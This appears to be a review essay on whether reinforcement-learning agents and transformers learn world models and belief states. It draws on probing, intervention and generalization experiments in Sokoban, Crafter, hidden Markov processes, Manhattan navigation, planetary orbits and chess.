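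Everything on the board is visible and moves have certain results, so the agent does not need a belief about hidden states. Bush and colleagues looked instead for a plan. They fitted linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. A probe given only the 32 numbers stored in memory for that square did far better than a probe given the board itself. The predictions for all squares together usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

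These routes changed while the agent was computing. In the examples Bush and colleagues describe, the network extended routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and gave up routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions of its later behavior kept improving over the 15 extra rounds of computation. During training, extra thinking time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point when the probes began to work well.

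The strongest evidence comes from changing the agent's plan. The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's memory by adding the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to one other square. They counted the change as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size.

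| Route that the researchers changed | Added to memory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | Probe's directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | Probe's directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | Random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked fairly often, and their success varied widely between sets, but the probe's directions did much better in every layer. The researchers specified only the start of the long route and the agent filled in the rest itself, so it could work out a route it would not otherwise have taken.

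The probes arguably decode the agent's own future behavior, not the rules of Sokoban. Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. This definition doesn't require an explicit world model, and their evidence that the agent evaluates plans consists mostly of examples. Nobody has extracted from this network a function that takes a board and an arbitrary move and returns the next board. But a procedure that extends routes only where a box can go has to contain the rules for pushing boxes, in a form the agent uses to choose its moves, which makes it much closer to a world model than the latent-state agent's habit is.

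It is unclear how common such agents are. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a network of a different design that plays Sokoban, and in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, make a similar claim on weaker evidence. Their agent learned from reward over 10 billion steps of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They edited parts of game states, left the rest unchanged, and measured how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. Players can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6 percent of cases the agent gave a higher value to a state with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe than to the same state with only one or neither. It valued a ripe plant above an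 unripe one in 99.3 percent of cases, and in 82 percent it valued nearby water more when it was thirsty and in poor health.

The edits rule out the simpler explanation that the agent just values seeing diamonds. It has evidently learned which combinations lead to reward. Naderi and colleagues conclude that its value function contains a world model, by which they mean the ability to predict the future. But the voucher and the lottery ticket have the same value and different futures, so a value function can be perfectly accurate without distinguishing them. An agent could also pass the diamond test if it had learned only that the two items together are worth a lot, without predicting that the diamond will end up in its inventory.

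The Crafter agent has no memory, although it sees only part of the map and gets most of its reward from doing things for the first time. It seems to use its inventory as a record of what it has done instead. When the researchers swapped the inventories of early and late states, both states had a lower predicted value with the late inventory than with the early one in 89 percent of pairs.

### New goals, untried actions and changed dynamics

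Three kinds of test can distinguish an agent that only tracks a belief from one that can also use the dynamics. Each test puts the agent in a situation where its existing action readout gives the wrong answer or none.

The oldest test changes the animal's goal. In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, which Akam and colleagues describe as the traditional standard, an animal learns to press one lever for one flavor of food and a second lever for another. Experimenters then make it ill after it eats one of the foods away from the levers. They return it to the levers but provide no food. An animal that predicts what each lever delivers will avoid the one for the food linked to illness, while an animal acting from habit will press both as before. Animals typically pass this test early in training and can fail it after long practice, which suggests that they stop using what they know about the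 dynamics once a habit works well enough.

It matters that the animal has no chance to practice with the new goal. Hennig and colleagues point out that a full belief is sufficient for any task in the same environment, so an agent could keep its memory when its goal changes. But it would need a new action readout, which it can get only by planning with the dynamics or by further trial and error. Most recurrent agents in these experiments have no input that could specify a new goal.

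Letcher and colleagues did use new goals, but they did the planning themselves, using a model they recovered from the agent's Q-values. In a maze with one exit, two squares at the same distance from it have the same value, so Q-values for that goal may not reveal which of them an action leads to. Q-values for more goals distinguish such squares. In a simulated building with four rooms, one goal was enough for nearly perfect recovery when moves were reliable, four when there was a random wind, and 20 when the agent was sometimes teleported. For a car that has to rock its way up a hill, agents trained to reach positions and agents trained to reach speeds yielded nearly the same model, so the agents had information that went well beyond their own goals.

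A second test is how the network handles actions that its policy would not choose. Lambrechts and colleagues ran part of this test by giving their networks histories in which some or all actions were random. The memory still carried more information about the belief after training than before, though less as the actions became more random. The update rule therefore works, at least roughly, after actions that the policy would avoid. But exploration had already exposed the networks to many such actions, and the researchers measured only what the memory held after an action, not whether the network could have predicted the result. Bush and colleagues' long routes come closer to testing prediction, because the agent had to work out where an unusual first move would lead.

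The size of a change in dynamics matters. A fixed rule might still work after the change in listening accuracy that Kuo and colleagues tried, but reversing the transitions, as in the experiment with mice, makes the old habit harmful. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the Sokoban agent replans when walls appear or disappear. These examples test whether the agent can apply its knowledge to a new layout, since the walls are visible and the rules for pushing boxes stay the same.

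| Study | New goal | Actions the policy would not choose | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambrechts and colleagues | No | Yes, for memory only | No |
| Hennig and colleagues | No | No actions in the task | No |
| Kuo and colleagues | No | No | Small change in listening accuracy |
| Akam and colleagues (mice) | No | No | Reversed transitions |
| Letcher and colleagues | Yes, but the researchers did the planning | Yes, in the recovered model | No |
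| Bush and colleagues | No | Yes, by altering the plan | New walls, same rules |
| Naderi and colleagues | No | No, edited states only | No |

None of these studies gave all three tests to a recurrent network that had to infer hidden states and had learned only from reward. In a demanding version, such an agent would watch the transitions reverse while no reward was available, and experimenters would then examine its first choice once rewards returned. An agent that relies on reinforcement would have had nothing to learn from, and a habit based on a correct belief would lead to the wrong choice.

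A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. Lambrechts and colleagues' networks discarded hidden variables that didn't affect their reward. If a new goal depended on one of those variables, an agent could fail because its memory no longer contained the relevant part of the belief, even if it had a perfect model of what each action did. Researchers would need to measure the memory as well as the behavior to tell whether the agent lacked that part of the belief or the model.

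## Belief states in next-token predictors

It is hard to tell whether an agent trained on reward can predict anything, because it outputs only actions or values. A network trained to predict sequences outputs a forecast at every step. Developers train large language models this way, on text divided into short pieces called *tokens*.

### Why prediction differs from control

A next-token predictor has a memory m, an update rule u and a readout q(x | m), which gives the probability of each possible next token x. It can generate a sequence just as a world model runs a simulation, except that there are no actions to choose. The probability of producing x_1, …, x_n in this way is

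q(x_1 | m_0) q(x_2 | m_1) ⋯ q(x_n | m_{n−1})

If the readout is exact after every history, this product is the true probability of the sequence, so the three parts together generate the observed process, whatever code the memory uses. A controller's parts may not generate the process it observes. For example, the tiger counter's readout is "open" or "listen", so running it requires a real room to supply the sounds.

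*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state for sequences as any function of the past from which one can predict the entire future as accurately as from the full past. Belief-equivalent memory meets this definition, which requires a belief state to suffice for prediction but not for control. The paper trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, so the network's memory should become self-predictive in Ni and colleagues' sense.

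### Two updates by hand

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. Their simplest example, Z1R, repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Its three hidden states can be named Zero, One and Random, after what comes next.

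An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit they see is a 1. It may have come from One, with probability 1/3, in which case the process is now in Random. Or it may have come from Random, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, in which case the process is now in Zero. Rescaling gives 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. If the next digit is also a 1, it can only have come from Random, so the process is certainly in Zero. If the next digit is a 0, it is equally likely to have come from Zero or Random, so One and Zero now each have probability 1/2.

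| Digits seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the one after it. If the next digit is a 0, the following digit must be a 1 in the first case and a 0 in the second. A recurrent network that merged the two beliefs would soon forecast worse than it could have. A transformer can look back at all the earlier digits and could in principle work out the difference later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications for transformers are less clear, which is why they ran experiments.

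### A fractal in a small transformer

The main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The new state produces its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted one inside it, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal made of three such copies of itself.

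The researchers trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter in sequences of up to ten letters, without giving it the hidden states. At each position, the network stores 64 numbers in its *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. For every possible input, they recorded these numbers as a vector a and computed the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that best fit b ≈ Wa + c.

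The fitted points reproduced the fractal. It sharpened gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20 percent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 percent. In a control, the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its connection to the letters. The regression then mapped every input to the center of the triangle, so a linear map could not have produced the fractal from just any activations.

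Mess3 has a drawback as a test, however, because the beliefs are a linear function of the next-letter probabilities. The probability that the next letter is A, for example, is 0.114 + 0.659 b(A), where b(A) is the belief that the process is in A's state. A linear probe therefore cannot distinguish a network that represents the beliefs from one that represents only the next-letter probabilities.

A second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched the distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that its next forecast didn't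 need, although the researchers could recover them only by combining the activations of all layers. Someone has since built a transformer by hand that solves the same task without this linear representation, so the task doesn't require it.

### "More than a world model"

In a 2024 forum post with the same title, Shai concludes that language models "learn more than a world model". Shai argues that tracking a process takes more structure than generating it. For example, Z1R and Mess3 each have three hidden states, but Z1R has seven belief states and Mess3 has infinitely many. A network that implemented all the transitions between beliefs, with their probabilities, would contain both the dynamics of the process and a method for locating its current state.

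Counting belief states is a poor way to measure knowledge. All the beliefs in Mess3 follow from Bayes' rule and two numbers, one for how often the state changes and one for how reliable the letters are. The researchers also tested only whether the network represents the belief states and their geometry, not whether it implements the update dynamics, as they state in both the post and the paper.

The regression provides some evidence about updating. It covered every possible input, so a good fit means that adding a letter changes the decoded belief roughly as Bayes' rule requires. It doesn't show how the network computes that change. In a transformer, each layer can read from earlier positions only what the layers below it have computed there. The final-layer belief at one position is therefore unavailable at the next, so the network cannot apply Bayes' rule to it to get the new belief.

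The best evidence that this transformer has learned the dynamics of Mess3 is how accurately it forecasts, because any model that predicts the process accurately can also generate it. The fractal shows how the network organizes the information it uses to forecast, though, as noted earlier, the fitted probe may supply some of that structure itself.

### How attention computes a belief

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer arrives at the belief. Bayes' rule works step by step, but the attention mechanism handles all positions at once. It adds up one contribution from each earlier letter, and in the first layer each contribution can depend only on that letter and its position. The natural estimate under this restriction is

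P(state now) + Σ_s [ P(state now | letter at s) − P(state now) ]

which starts from the long-run probabilities and adds a separate correction for each letter. In Mess3, if x is the probability of moving to each other state, the correction from a letter n steps back shrinks by a factor of (1 − 3x)^n.

Suppose x is 0.15 and each state produces its own letter with probability 0.6. A single A raises the probability of A's state by 0.267, from 0.333 to 0.6. An A one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much. After two As, adding both corrections to 0.333 gives 0.747, close to the exact probability of 0.735. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93 while the exact probability approaches 0.82, because the sum doesn't account for how much the letters' evidence overlaps.

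Piotrowski and colleagues found this approximate geometry in the network just after attention. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, transformed it into the exact belief geometry. The attention weights also shrank with distance, as predicted. The match was best when letters were not too reliable. For the version of Mess3 in Shai and colleagues' experiment, the formula would give a "probability" of 1.29 after two As, so attention alone cannot be using it there.

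When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the theory predicts that one attention head will not be enough. Networks with one head did perform worse, and adding a second head solved the problem.

These results are better evidence than the fractal that the network has learned the dynamics. The rate at which attention falls off comes from T, the size of each correction comes from Z, and the network uses both to forecast. By contrast, the tiger counter is the same for a wide range of listening accuracies.

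In a July 2025 report, Simplex, a research organization that Shai and Riechers founded, extended the theory to data from several sources. A predictor of such data has to infer both which source is active and that source's current state, and the resulting belief is called Bayes-adaptive. In one example, a sequence comes from one of 29 coins whose chances of heads range from 1/30 to 29/30. After a single head, an ideal predictor gives another head a probability of 0.66. If the coin is fair, the predictor's average loss rises from 1 bit to 1.07 bits before returning toward 1. Trained networks showed the same temporary rise.

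Large language models also represent belief states for processes that first appear in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. They chose processes that the language models could predict nearly optimally. Forecasts improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the language model. When the researchers replaced the decoded belief state with an unrelated one, the forecasts became much worse, so the language models were using that part of their activations.

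The forecasts were less impressive. One model was typically about as accurate as a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Recent letters carry much of the evidence about the state, so a short-range rule could account for some of the probes' success.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A next-token predictor can be nearly exact and still be far from the process that generates the tokens, even though an exact predictor must contain that process. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until all are full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the game and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Most positions differ only in which moves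 will be legal much later, so checking one move at a time reveals almost nothing about whether a program tracks the state of the game.

Their two tests look beyond the next token. The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows a continuation after only one of them when it is legal only there.

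In the main experiment, the researchers trained transformers on directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and one from random walks. The starting point and the moves determine the current intersection, so a correct belief state always assigns probability 1 to a single intersection. At least 96 percent of the routes the models generated were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen move with a random legal one.

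| Training routes | Top prediction is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions. The map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

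The first two models show that a probe can find the state in a network even when the network's forecasts differ between histories that lead to that state. After two routes to the same corner, a probe can identify the corner from the network's activations, but those activations also differ in ways that affect which moves the model allows next. Mikulik and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they compared trained networks with ideal agents in both directions.

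The compression score is strict. A pair of routes scores zero if the model allows even one continuation after one route but not the other, where allowing a continuation means giving each of its moves a probability above 1 percent. Small differences near that threshold can therefore lower the score sharply. The random-walk model scored only 0.50 but handled detours well, so it probably represented the streets better than the score suggests. The detour test doesn't depend on a threshold, and the other two models did badly on it.

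### Planets and new tasks

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory of ideal predictors doesn't specify how a network will generalize to sequences outside its training data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied generalization to new tasks, reasoning that a network that has learned the true states should use them when it learns a new task from a few examples.

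"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" describes a transformer with 109 million parameters trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. It was then trained further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the other forces poorly. In a larger version of the experiment, a search for the formula that best described the transformer's predicted forces gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five formulas were wrong, and three didn't include distance. For a model that received the true positions, velocities and masses, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

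Researchers gave each position in the board game Othello a random label and trained networks to predict the labels from a small number of examples. A network that had learned the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On this measure, a transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. When the researchers trained networks to output the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. A perfect predictor could not treat two such boards as the same, because different moves may become legal later.

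These experiments test how a network learns, so a failure doesn't prove that its original forecasts ignored the true state. The force test also requires information about a planet's mass, since the force on the planet is proportional to it. But mass barely affects the planet's orbit, so a network trained on positions has almost no way to learn the mass. That doesn't explain why the formulas were also wrong about distance.

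Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, and it never fully learned which tokens stood for nearby places. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

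- With 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9.
- With two past positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the ellipse with only about 0.9.

Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately 2r_t − r_{t−1} + aΔt², where r is the position and a is the acceleration. A network given only two positions therefore has to calculate something like the acceleration, whereas one given 100 can fit an ellipse and extend it. The networks that fit ellipses made better long-range forecasts.

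So generic transformers can learn the force law, but they can also predict accurately without learning it. The difference would matter if a spacecraft fired its engine. An ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would not match its new orbit, but Newton's rule would work again once there were two positions from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will generalize better.

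### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 transformers trained on chess games with a method that needs no probability threshold. In this method, an opponent plays the legal moves most likely to make the model answer with an illegal one. The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time on ordinary test games, but none was reliable against this opponent. The opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97 percent of games against every model trained on random games. It succeeded in 39 percent of games against a model trained on 16 million human games, and in 86 percent when the games began with 60 random moves.

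A linear probe could still decode the board from these networks. In another attack on the model trained on human games, about four-fifths of its illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so the network had the information needed to reject those moves but didn't use it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has little causal influence on most of the models' moves. But their probe read only the last layer, where a network has almost finished choosing its move, so the board might have had more influence in earlier layers.

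### From watching to acting

Even a perfect predictor may be unable to forecast what would happen if an agent acted differently. Suppose a network learns from records of the optimal tiger player, who opens a door only after hearing the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. In these records, opening a door leads to the prize 97 percent of the time, so the network can forecast a 97 percent chance of the prize whenever a door opens, regardless of the earlier sounds. To predict when the player will open a door, it must also track the difference between the two counts, so it has belief-equivalent memory as well as perfect forecasts.

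Suppose an agent uses this network to plan. The network still predicts a 97 percent chance of the prize for opening a door before any sound, which would make the average reward 6.68. The real chance is 50 percent, and the average reward is −45. The records never include opening a door before any sound, so this error does not increase the training loss.

Even if the records include every action, the problem can remain. Suppose the players in the records were secretly told where the tiger is and always open the other door. Both doors then appear equally often in the records, and both always lead to the prize. A perfect predictor will forecast the prize for either door, but an agent without the secret information will meet the tiger half the time. This happens because a player's choice in the records is evidence about where the tiger is, but the agent's own choice isn't.

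We can see what is needed by writing out the forecast after history h and action a:

P(o | h, a) = Σ_{s'} Z(o | s', a) Σ_s T(s' | s, a) P(s | h, a)

Planning requires the same formula with the ordinary belief P(s | h) in place of P(s | h, a). The two are equal if the recorded player chose actions using only the history and chance. If the player also had a nonzero probability of taking each action after each history, a perfect predictor must correctly forecast the results of every action. Such a predictor contains a world model in the sense used here, at least for observable results.

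*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for two agents that respond to each other's outputs. If the agents' internal states start out independent, an observer's beliefs about them stay independent, so the observer can track each separately. Secret information about the tiger would violate this condition. The researchers trained transformers on the combined outputs of two such agents and found the two beliefs in separate parts of the activations, with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing one belief moved the forecast about 98 percent of the way to what the new belief implied, although this did not work for every process tested. A passive predictor can therefore learn to separate beliefs about an actor from beliefs about what the actor is responding to. The experiments did not test inputs that the other agent would never send.

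In the Manhattan experiment, the random walks came closest to meeting both conditions because they didn't favor efficient routes, and the model trained on them handled detours best. But in the chess experiment, the opponent forced a model trained on ten million random games into illegal moves far more often than the one trained on 16 million human games. Random play can produce any legal move, but ten million games cover only a tiny fraction of the positions that an opponent can reach.
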